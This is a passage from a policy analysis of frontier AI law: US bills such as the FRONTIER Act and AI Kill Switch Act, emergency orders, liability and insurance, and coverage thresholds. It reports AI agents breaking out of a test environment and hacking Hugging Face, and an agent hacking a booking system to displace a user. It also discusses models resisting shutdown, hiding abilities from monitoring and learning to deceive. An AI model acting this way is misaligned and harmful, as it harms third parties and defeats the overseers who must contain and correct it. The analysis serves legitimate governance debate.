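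The assessor would report at least every six months, to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to say what it will do about any problems, and the assessor another seven to judge whether that is enough. The bill itself wouldn't require the developer to make the corrections, though the department's regulations could. The developer would choose its assessor, but the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to check the first, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke an assessor's licence if the models it passed proved inadequately protected. Injured people could sue the assessor only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

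The bill's definition of an incident is wider than California's. It includes any unauthorized access to model weights and any loss of control, even if nobody is hurt. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets "loss of control" to include any model that breaks out of its test environment. Under that interpretation, OpenAI would have owed a report on the Hugging Face breach by 23 July, the day the sponsors introduced the bill.

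### The emergency order

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. As in California's SB 53, a catastrophic risk need only be a "foreseeable and material" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now but the disaster doesn't have to be close, so the Secretary might be able to stop a model that could plausibly cause a catastrophe next year. A court could well read "imminent" more strictly.

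The Secretary could start with a provisional order, based only on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explained in writing why there was no time. The developer could then ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define that phrase. In federal contracting, where officials can suspend a company on adequate evidence, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not".

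A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons. If the department has published methods for assessing such risks, the Secretary must also apply them. The order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary has to lift it once the danger has passed.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing, and if it waits until then, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide. The provisional order expires on 15 April at the latest. If the Secretary issues a final order on 10 April, it runs until 9 July. The developer can challenge the decision in court only once the final order has been issued. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., would hear all these cases. It could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but not just because the judge would have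 weighed the evidence differently. The order would normally stay in force during the case. Violating it could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Under the bill, no court could review a provisional order that never became final, except to decide whether the law itself was constitutional. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, and an order that short would probably never reach a judge. The bill stops the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order on the same facts, but a few weeks off the market can be expensive for a developer. Congress could easily allow a court to review the first order.

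Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) also describes the bill's emergency order as the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But this limit would apply only when officials cite that risk, so a Secretary who wanted to avoid the hearing might still use export controls and cite a different danger.

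### What Trahan would change

In August, after the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for the bill to include language on containing AI systems, and for a committee to take it up in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would let stricter state laws stand. It would also expand incident reporting, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize. Developers would face disclosure and audit requirements when AI does much of the work on their next models with "little human involvement" (recursive self-improvement). Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

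The original bill already covers risks from internal use, but it doesn't specifically require developers to disclose how much of a new model's development AI systems carried out. A useful disclosure would cover which research tasks the AI systems do, which decisions people still approve, and how closely anyone reads the results before approving them. It is hard to decide when the duty should begin. If any help from AI triggers it, it will cover every developer whose engineers use a coding assistant. If it begins only when human involvement is "little", a company can avoid it by having an employee approve each step without checking much.

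### How the other proposals compare

| Proposal | What it covers | What the government could do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Senate draft** | The most capable models | Block a release | Before release |
| **AI Kill Switch Act** | Systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million the year before | Order anything from closing accounts to a full shutdown | After a covered incident |
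| **Hawley-Blumenthal bill** | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Penalize a company that releases a model without taking part in federal tests | Before release |
| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** | "Superintelligence", and advanced AI development generally | Enforce a ban on release and a pause on development | The pause would last until a new safety agency exists |

The Senate draft would give officials the widest discretion over releases. John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated it. Stan says the draft would require companies to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let them challenge a decision to block a model in federal court. The negotiators hadn't settled how much power officials would have, and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work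 with government experts. The talks stalled before anyone published a text, so it is unclear how dangerous a model would have to be before officials could block it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has lower harm thresholds than the FRONTIER Act, but it doesn't allow an order until an incident has occurred. An incident can be unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. It can also be conduct that is harmless in itself, such as a system interfering with its own shutdown or hiding an ability from monitoring software. A test showing that a model could help someone build a weapon would not be enough to justify an order.

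The response has to be proportionate. The Department of Homeland Security would consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system down, disable one of its abilities or move customers to an earlier version, as well as shut it down. These intermediate steps matter because a hospital or power company may depend on the model, and the department would have to consider the risk of disrupting them. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order. The department would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court, apparently at once, which is much sooner than under the FRONTIER Act. But the order would have no expiry date.

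Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before releasing an advanced model. This resembles a licence, except that developers would not have to pass the tests. That avoids the problem of choosing a pass mark, but the department might discover a serious danger and have no power under the bill to stop the release.

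Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the bill's criteria for superintelligence: the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission, and to keep operating when a human tries to shut it down. Existing models arguably meet the first two, and the Hugging Face breach suggests they meet the second. If a system has to meet all the criteria, whether the bill covers it will depend largely on the third, and developers would have to test whether a model resists shutdown without the model recognizing the test. The pause would avoid some of these definitional problems, but it would also stop research that might make the models safer.

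### What drugs and nuclear reactors suggest about prior approval

American drug law has used both a power to block new drugs and a requirement for prior approval. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, made with a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. A company could start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected.

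In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more. Each request restarted the 60-day review period. Late in 1961, doctors abroad connected the drug with severe birth defects. The following year Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked and to get FDA approval before selling them.

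The power to block kept thalidomide off the American market, largely because the company had to hand over its evidence first, though defenders of prior approval can reasonably say that patients shouldn't depend on having a reviewer as stubborn as Kelsey. The law's worst gap was its loose supervision of trials. While the company waited for a decision, it sent the drug to more than 1,000 doctors to test, and some of their patients had babies with severe defects. An AI law that controls only public releases would have a similar gap for models that a company uses internally.

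The main drawback of requiring approval is delay. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman reported that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. His critics replied that the decline had begun earlier and happened in other countries too. Better evidence comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster approvals saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe caused the loss of at most 56,000. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Extra staff can make approval much faster, but a deadline may push reviewers into approving a product they don't yet understand.

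An AI agency would know less about the models it reviews than the FDA knows about drugs. Clinical trials measure a drug's effects on patients, and no test measures a model's effects nearly as well. A drug's formula also stays the same after approval, while developers change their models every few months. If a developer produced a new model every four months and each review took three, the public would always be using a model at least three months old while the developer used the new one itself. The delay would also hold back benefits. For example, people who need to repair software flaws would have to wait for a model that finds them.

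Requiring approval can also protect established companies, because newcomers may not be able to afford the process. NuScale, an American company that designs small nuclear reactors, says it spent more than $500 million preparing its design and application. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began its review in 2017 and certified the design in 2023. A cost like that would deter most start-ups, but it is small for a developer that spends $10 billion on AI. A bigger danger for frontier AI is that an agency short of expertise would treat the leading company's methods as the standard and make rivals justify doing things differently.

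Regulators still need to monitor a system after they license it. In March 1979, about a year after the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania got its operating licence, a valve stuck open and the reactor partly melted down. A similar valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but the warning had not reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

All this supports prior approval mainly for releases that a company can't reverse. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and alter them, and no later order can recover every copy. The office of Rep. Lieu accepts that the Kill Switch Act, as written, would not apply to open-weight models. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it quickly, as Anthropic did in June, so a power to block or stop the model could provide much of the protection of prior approval with less delay. That power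 would offer less protection if the model can do great harm within hours, or if thieves have already copied it.

### Can officials stop what they can't see?

Officials can use an emergency power only if they know about the emergency. OpenAI's agents had finished attacking Hugging Face before OpenAI realized that its agents were responsible, so an order to stop the attack would have come too late. To act earlier, officials would have needed to know how OpenAI was containing its agents.

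The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary several sources of information, including incident reports and the reports on internal risks. The most useful source is probably the licensed assessor, which would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of deciding that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But only very large developers would need an assessor. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and those developers would not need an assessor until a year after Commerce licensed the first suitable one. The Secretary could issue emergency orders from the day the bill became law, but might rely on companies' own reports, tips and voluntary tests for the first 18 months or more.

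The Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security subpoena documents and testimony, and inspect a company's premises to check that it had obeyed an order. The FRONTIER Act would grant no similar subpoena power, and would be stronger with one.

The proposals also differ on models that a company uses only internally. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop internal use or a training run. An order would normally extend to new models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs. The Kill Switch Act applies only to systems offered to outsiders, and the Senate's power to block would apply to releases. Neither would clearly have let officials stop the internal model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

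An order against internal use of a model is harder to check than one against public release, because customers can't see whether the model is still running. Officials would depend on the company's records, its employees and any outsiders working there. But such an order also disrupts fewer people, since no hospital or business loses a service it relies on. The FRONTIER Act applies the same standard to internal use and public release, although a mistaken order against internal use would often do less harm to the public.

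### The outlook in Congress

Neither House bill had reached a floor vote by the end of November. The FRONTIER Act was with the Energy and Commerce Committee and the science committee, and the Kill Switch Act was with the Homeland Security Committee. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who wrote the Kill Switch Act, wants the House to pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will expire and have to be reintroduced. Broadband Breakfast reports that House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair on 18 November, which will give him more influence over the agenda. He is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

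In the new Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. They will need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties in mid-November, so it starts with more Republican support than most rival bills. But Trahan may advance her version without Obernolte.

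Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, will join the House in January and wants independently verified safety standards, with fines for breaking them. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill against models capable of recursive self-improvement, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorized systems. House Democrats must also decide who will handle these bills. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one because it would take work away from them.

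## How far can liability replace rules set in advance?

Liability can replace many detailed rules where victims can trace a harm to a company and the company can pay for it. It is much less effective against the catastrophes that frontier AI laws address, because almost no company could pay for one. The Trump administration is still relying on it. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts told her that existing law may be too weak for that role.

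### What a claimant has to prove

A person injured by a company's carelessness can sue for negligence. The claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused an injury that the law recognizes (Keith 2026, in *Panel*). Courts often judge a precaution by comparing its cost with the expected harm it would have prevented. The harm must also have been foreseeable. After the events of 2026, a developer would have difficulty claiming that it could not foresee an agent breaking into computers, and Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expects foreseeability to become easier to argue if such break-ins become more common.

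Cause can be harder to prove than carelessness. Suppose a company skipped a precaution that would have cut the yearly chance of an accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and the accident happened. On these figures alone, there is a 50 per cent chance that the precaution would have prevented it. The claimant loses, because they have to show that the chance was more than 50 per cent. Internal logs might provide the missing evidence, but the claimant has to get them from the company first.

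Product liability covers injuries from a defective design or a missing warning. Lawyers call it strict, but in many states a claimant who challenges a design must show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which is close to proving negligence. The law is also unclear on whether an AI model is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The parties later settled, so no higher court ruled on the point. A product claim would be a poor fit for the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI never sold the model mainly responsible.

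Under true strict liability, a claimant has to prove only that the defendant caused the harm. American courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, meaning uncommon ones that put others at great risk even when people take care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that frontier AI development belongs in this category, alongside his examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. Courts have kept the category narrow, and a developer would reply that AI is in common use because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. Weil's argument is the stronger one if the activity is training frontier models, which few companies do.

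*Strict Liability versus Negligence*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1980), explains that the choice between negligence and strict liability also affects how much risky activity a company undertakes. Under negligence, a careful company doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to count them when it decides whether to release another model. Strict liability gives it a reason to count them, because it has to pay for those accidents too.

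Victims of hacking might also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. It requires intent, and no court has decided how to find intent when a program breaks in without a human instruction (Minnesota Lawyer, *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, 2026). The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) thinks the act's recklessness clause could still cover a company that switches off a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to outside networks. But under that clause only the damage can be reckless, and the unauthorized access must still be intentional. The act also bars private suits over the negligent design of software, which a developer would certainly raise in its defense.

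State attorneys general can sue under consumer protection and public nuisance law, as California is doing against OpenAI. Before California sued, Alan Raul of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that a creative lawyer could apply consumer law to an internal test, "but a wise judge would not accept it."

A claimant must also choose whom to sue. In Australia, a user asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else (Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026)). The user set the goal, the developer trained the model, and another company may have built the agent. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term can determine whether the provider or its customer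 pays. But the person removed from the class never agreed to it, so it can't stop them from suing either one.

### Shavell's comparison with regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell identified four factors that decide whether lawsuits or safety rules control a risk better.

He first asked who knows more about the risk. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which makes sense if the company understands the danger and the cost of reducing it better than an official does. Frontier developers usually do, though government specialists may know more about weapons, and nobody fully understands the models.

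Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can lose. A developer worth $5 billion has the same financial reason to avoid a $5 billion accident as a $100 billion one. Regulation doesn't have this weakness, since an inspector can require a precaution whatever the company is worth.

Some companies also escape lawsuits. Each victim may lose too little to justify hiring a lawyer, the harm may appear years later, or nobody may be able to trace its source. The person who lost a place in a fitness class will probably not sue. If a terrorist gets help from a model, investigators may never learn which model it was, and even if they do, the developer will blame the terrorist.

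Liability costs less to administer than regulation, because courts are needed only after harm occurs, while regulators have to be paid every year. This advantage matters little for frontier AI, since supervising perhaps a dozen developers would cost a tiny fraction of the potential harm.

The main reasons to regulate catastrophic risks in advance are therefore that developers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause or may escape being sued. Developers also know more about the risks than regulators do, which is a reason to keep liability as well. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell showed that using both is generally best, since regulators lack information and companies don't expect to pay for all the harm they do. The regulator can then set a lower minimum standard than it would need without liability, because liability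 gives unusually risky firms a reason to exceed it.

### A firm with too little to lose

Suppose a precaution costs $30 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion harm from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. It saves the public $500 million a year in expected harm (0.5 per cent of $100 billion), so it is worth having. But a firm with only $5 billion to lose saves just $25 million a year (0.5 per cent of $5 billion). It will decline the precaution, even if it is strictly liable and certain to lose in court.

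Now suppose the law requires the firm to carry $20 billion of insurance. If the premium equals the insurer's expected payout, the firm would pay $200 million a year without the precaution and $100 million with it. Spending $30 million on the precaution therefore saves the firm $100 million on its premium. The firm also still stands to lose its own $5 billion, because the harm is larger than the cover.

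| | Yearly cost without the precaution | Yearly cost with it | The firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No insurance** | $50 million expected loss | $30 million precaution + $25 million expected loss = $55 million | Decline |
| **$20 billion of cover, priced to reflect the precaution** | $200 million premium + $50 million expected loss = $250 million | $30 million + $100 million premium + $25 million = $155 million | Take it |
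| **$20 billion of cover at a flat $150 million** | $150 million + $50 million = $200 million | $30 million + $150 million + $25 million = $205 million | Decline |

The last row shows why compulsory insurance alone isn't enough. If the insurer can't tell whether the firm has taken the precaution, it charges the same either way, and the firm loses the incentive to take it. To find out, the insurer has to inspect the firm, test its safeguards and judge how much they reduce the risk, much as a regulator would. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, from the Casualty Actuarial Society, calls the pricing of this risk unsettled. Insurers usually base prices on past claims, and there have been no AI catastrophes to provide them.

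Even with well-priced insurance, a firm can still spend too little on precautions. With $25 billion at stake in total, the firm will pay up to $125 million a year for a precaution that halves the risk, while the public would gain from one costing up to $500 million. This gap is smaller for richer companies. Any firm with more than $6 billion to lose would take the $30 million precaution without insurance, and the largest developers are worth far more than that. But even they could not pay in full for a harm of $10 trillion.

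Insurance cover of $20 billion may also be hard to find. Keith reports that panellists discussed a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law on nuclear accidents. Each American nuclear operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator contributes. The pool totals about $16 billion, and the act caps what the industry owes. A similar pool for AI would give developers a reason to watch each other, since each would pay for the others' accidents, but with a cap, liability would give them no reason to prevent harm above that amount.

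### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. Weil proposes that courts charge developers for that risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it. The developer would pay for the damage it did, plus punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe it risked.

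Suppose a developer is considering releasing a model with a flaw that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $1 billion. The flaw also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a small accident that does $20 million of damage. To make the developer take the full $1 billion into account before release, a court would have to award $10 billion in punitive damages after the small accident, because 10 per cent of $10 billion is $1 billion. If only half of such accidents led to a successful suit, the award would have to be $20 billion.

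American law doesn't allow this now. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the actual damages would satisfy the Constitution. The award here would be 500 times the actual damages. The court added in 2007 that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish harm to people outside the case. A statute that set out the formula in advance would give companies fair warning, but it might still fail for these reasons.

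Estimating the probability of catastrophe is just as big a problem. If one expert puts it at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the award would be $10 billion under the first estimate and $1 billion under the second, and a jury has little basis for choosing between them. The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors would face the same difficulty, but they would specialize in making such estimates.

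Developers might also prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. A company could block the embarrassing errors that lead to lawsuits but not address a model's tendency to evade control. Replying to comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that this was a danger. He proposes making punitive damages largest where reducing the small harm would also reduce the large one. That is the right principle, but courts would also have to estimate how much reducing one harm reduces the other. The scheme also does nothing about a catastrophe that happens without a smaller accident first.

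Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the basic problem, which is that developers impose risks on people who have no say in them. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, he also wants insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous abilities. The insurance would help pay awards that a developer couldn't cover alone. But somebody would have to measure those abilities and set the required coverage before any harm occurred, so his plan also needs a regulator.

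### Europe's new product law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

The directive also makes a defect and a causal link easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption. These provisions would help when the evidence is in a company's internal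 logs, but a claimant who could show only an even chance of a defect or causal link would still need to show more.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, so Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used it after the July breach. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work at all. A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence. This exception could be important for AI because researchers often discover what a model can do only after its release.

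The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for fault-based claims. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had led to what its AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A business harmed by an AI agent therefore still depends on national fault rules, which differ between countries.

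### The liability bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in October 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the bill would make a business liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage by hacking. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop either one.

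The test for operators is awkward because recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a risk, and it is unclear how a court would find that in software. The test for developers avoids this problem because it depends on what the company knew and did, which makes it close to negligence. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI knew that its agents could hack because it was testing that ability, so a trial would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. But the developer test is a low standard for a crime. Participants in Keith's panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful.

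Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. This change would matter most to victims like Hugging Face, which have no contract with the developer and may struggle to show that the developer owed them a duty of care.

An older Senate bill, Hawley and Dick Durbin's AI LEAD Act, would apply to AI products more generally. A claimant could win by proving that the developer failed to take reasonable care, for instance in designing the product, and that this failure was a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of the harm (Congress.wiki). The bill would also allow claims over defective and unreasonably dangerous products, and would restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026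 has similar provisions, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). None of these proposals had become law by early December.

### The shield that Illinois considered

In February 2026, Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, which would have reduced frontier AI developers' liability. The bill covered harms that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage, including through chemical, biological or nuclear weapons (Fortune, 2026). A developer would not have been liable for these harms if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*).

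OpenAI supported SB 3444, while Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic's head of state policy, Cesar Fernandez, told Fortune that transparency law should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The bill was still in committee in April, and SB 315, which Illinois enacted in July, contains no such liability shield.

A company has some reason to want a liability shield. Damages without a clear limit can deter investors and insurers, and even without a shield, victims of a $100 billion harm would recover only a small part of their losses from a $5 billion firm. But the shield would have given companies the wrong incentive at its threshold. A merely careless developer could have owed $900 million for an accident that did $900 million of damage, and nothing for one that did $1.1 billion. The firm in the insurance example would not have been liable for the $100 billion harm unless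 it was reckless, so the $30 million precaution would have saved it nothing. Publishing a report would have been a small burden in exchange for this protection, especially as the bill did not require the report to describe good safeguards.

### How rules and lawsuits affect each other

Under ordinary American negligence law, following a safety rule is evidence of care but does not rule out liability, because a court can find that the rule was only a minimum and that a careful company would have done more. In 2009, for instance, the Supreme Court let a musician who had lost an arm keep her damages from a drug maker, although the FDA had approved the drug's warning label. A year earlier it had blocked a similar suit over a heart catheter, because Congress had written the law on medical devices differently. A legislature can therefore make compliance a full defence, some evidence or no defence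 at all. California's SB 813 used the middle option for audits.

Making compliance with a rule a full defence against liability gives companies certainty and a strong reason to comply. This is reasonable if the rule is good and an outsider has checked that the company follows it. It is dangerous for a law like SB 53, because a developer can satisfy the law with a weak plan it wrote itself and would then be immune from liability.

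In California, a court presumes negligence if a company broke a safety law meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm they suffered. The company can rebut this presumption, and the claimant still has to prove that the violation caused the harm. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, but a victim might still use a violation as evidence in an ordinary negligence case. Since a large developer violates SB 53 by departing from its own framework, doing so could support a claim for damages much larger than the $1 million fine. No court has decided whether that argument works.

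Published frameworks may matter even when nobody has broken one. If ten developers test for network intrusion before a release and an eleventh doesn't, a claimant can cite the ten developers' frameworks as evidence of what reasonable care requires. But courts don't have to accept common practice as sufficient. In 1928, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, yet an appeals court held the owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

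The same documents can make developers more guarded about what they write. A detailed risk assessment helps a claimant prove that the company foresaw the harm, and an ambitious plan gives a jury more promises to compare with the company's conduct. Courts often treat internal policies as evidence without letting them set the legal standard, partly so that companies aren't punished for aiming high. A statute can also discourage developers from writing less by specifying what every plan must contain, as the FRONTIER Act would. Leaving out a risk assessment would then be a violation in itself and would gain the company little in court.

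## Which companies should a law cover, and may states go further than Congress?

A frontier AI law should start with the few companies that do the riskiest work and let officials add others as dangerous models become cheaper to train. American laws cover a reasonable first group of companies but make it hard to add more. States may go further than Congress for now, because no federal statute stops them. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would take away much of that freedom, but the revision Lori Trahan outlined in November would preserve most of it.

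### Six ways to set a law's reach

The table compares how six definitions apply to three difficult cases: a capable model that cost little to train, a model whose weights anyone can download, and a model that a company uses only internally.

| What triggers the law | Example | Cheap training | Open weights | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training computation** | 10^25 operations in the EU, 10^26 in California and New York | Misses efficient models | Covers the original developer, but may miss people who modify a copy | Covered, if the law applies before release |
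| **Development cost** | $100 million of computing (AI Kill Switch Act) | Misses efficient models, and larger ones as chips get cheaper | Same gap | Covered, if the law applies before release |
| **Revenue** | $500 million a year (SB 53's heaviest duties) | Misses developers with few sales | Misses developers that earn little because they give models away | Misses a laboratory with no product |
| **Measured capability** | A score on a test of hacking ability | Covered, if somebody tests the model | Covers the release, but nobody may test modified copies | Depends on the developer's own tests |
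| **Use** | AI in hiring or lending (EU high-risk rules) | Covered | Covers businesses, but does little to deter criminals | Misses dangers that arise during training |
| **The company** | $1 billion a year spent on AI research | Misses small developers | Covers large developers, but misses people who modify a copy | Covered |

Training computation was once a rough guide to a model's capability, as Caputo (2025) explains, and regulators could track the resources that large runs need. But computation is only an indirect measure of danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research had found models trained with more than 10^26 operations especially likely to cause a catastrophe.

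DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, shows how capable a model can be with relatively little training computation. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters a model uses for each piece of text, times the number of pieces it trains on. For DeepSeek-V3 that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. In the company's own tests, the model still performed close to the best American models of the time.

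A training threshold also does not count the computation a model uses while answering a question, and more of that computation can improve its answers. OpenAI's o1 models, released in September 2024, work this way. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the small version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though its training had almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations.

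Even the training total depends on what the law counts. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on its main run, 1 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, 2 × 10^25 to generate training data with another model, and 3 × 10^25 on runs that fail. The main run and reinforcement learning total 9 × 10^25, just below the American threshold, but all four total 1.4 × 10^26, which is above it. The FRONTIER Act expressly counts the original run and later modifications, but doesn't mention generating training data or failed runs. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that leaving out repeated and discarded work would let developers hide much of what they did.

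As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 operations, so a computation threshold eventually covers firms nowhere near the frontier. A cost threshold has the opposite problem, because $100 million buys more computation and larger models become exempt. The final version of California's vetoed SB 1047 required models to meet both thresholds, which protected small firms but still left efficient models uncovered.

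Revenue is easy to check, but a revenue threshold can miss well-funded laboratories. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling anything. Even the FRONTIER Act's lower revenue threshold of $50 million over three years would exempt such a company from publishing a safety framework, however much it spent. The company would still have to report incidents if it trained a model above 10^26 operations.

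Measured capability is the criterion closest to what legislators care about. But if a bad test result brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to run the test. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this incentive perverse because the public depends on developers to discover what their models can do. Anthropic noticed a similar problem with its own thresholds.

A law based on how AI is used can cover far more businesses than one based on models. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans for AI that could materially affect access to jobs, loans and other services. Read literally, the bill might have required a plan from a firm that advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. Yet a model that learns during training to deceive people is dangerous before anyone uses it, and a customer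 is unlikely to detect the problem.

### Should the law regulate the company instead of the model?

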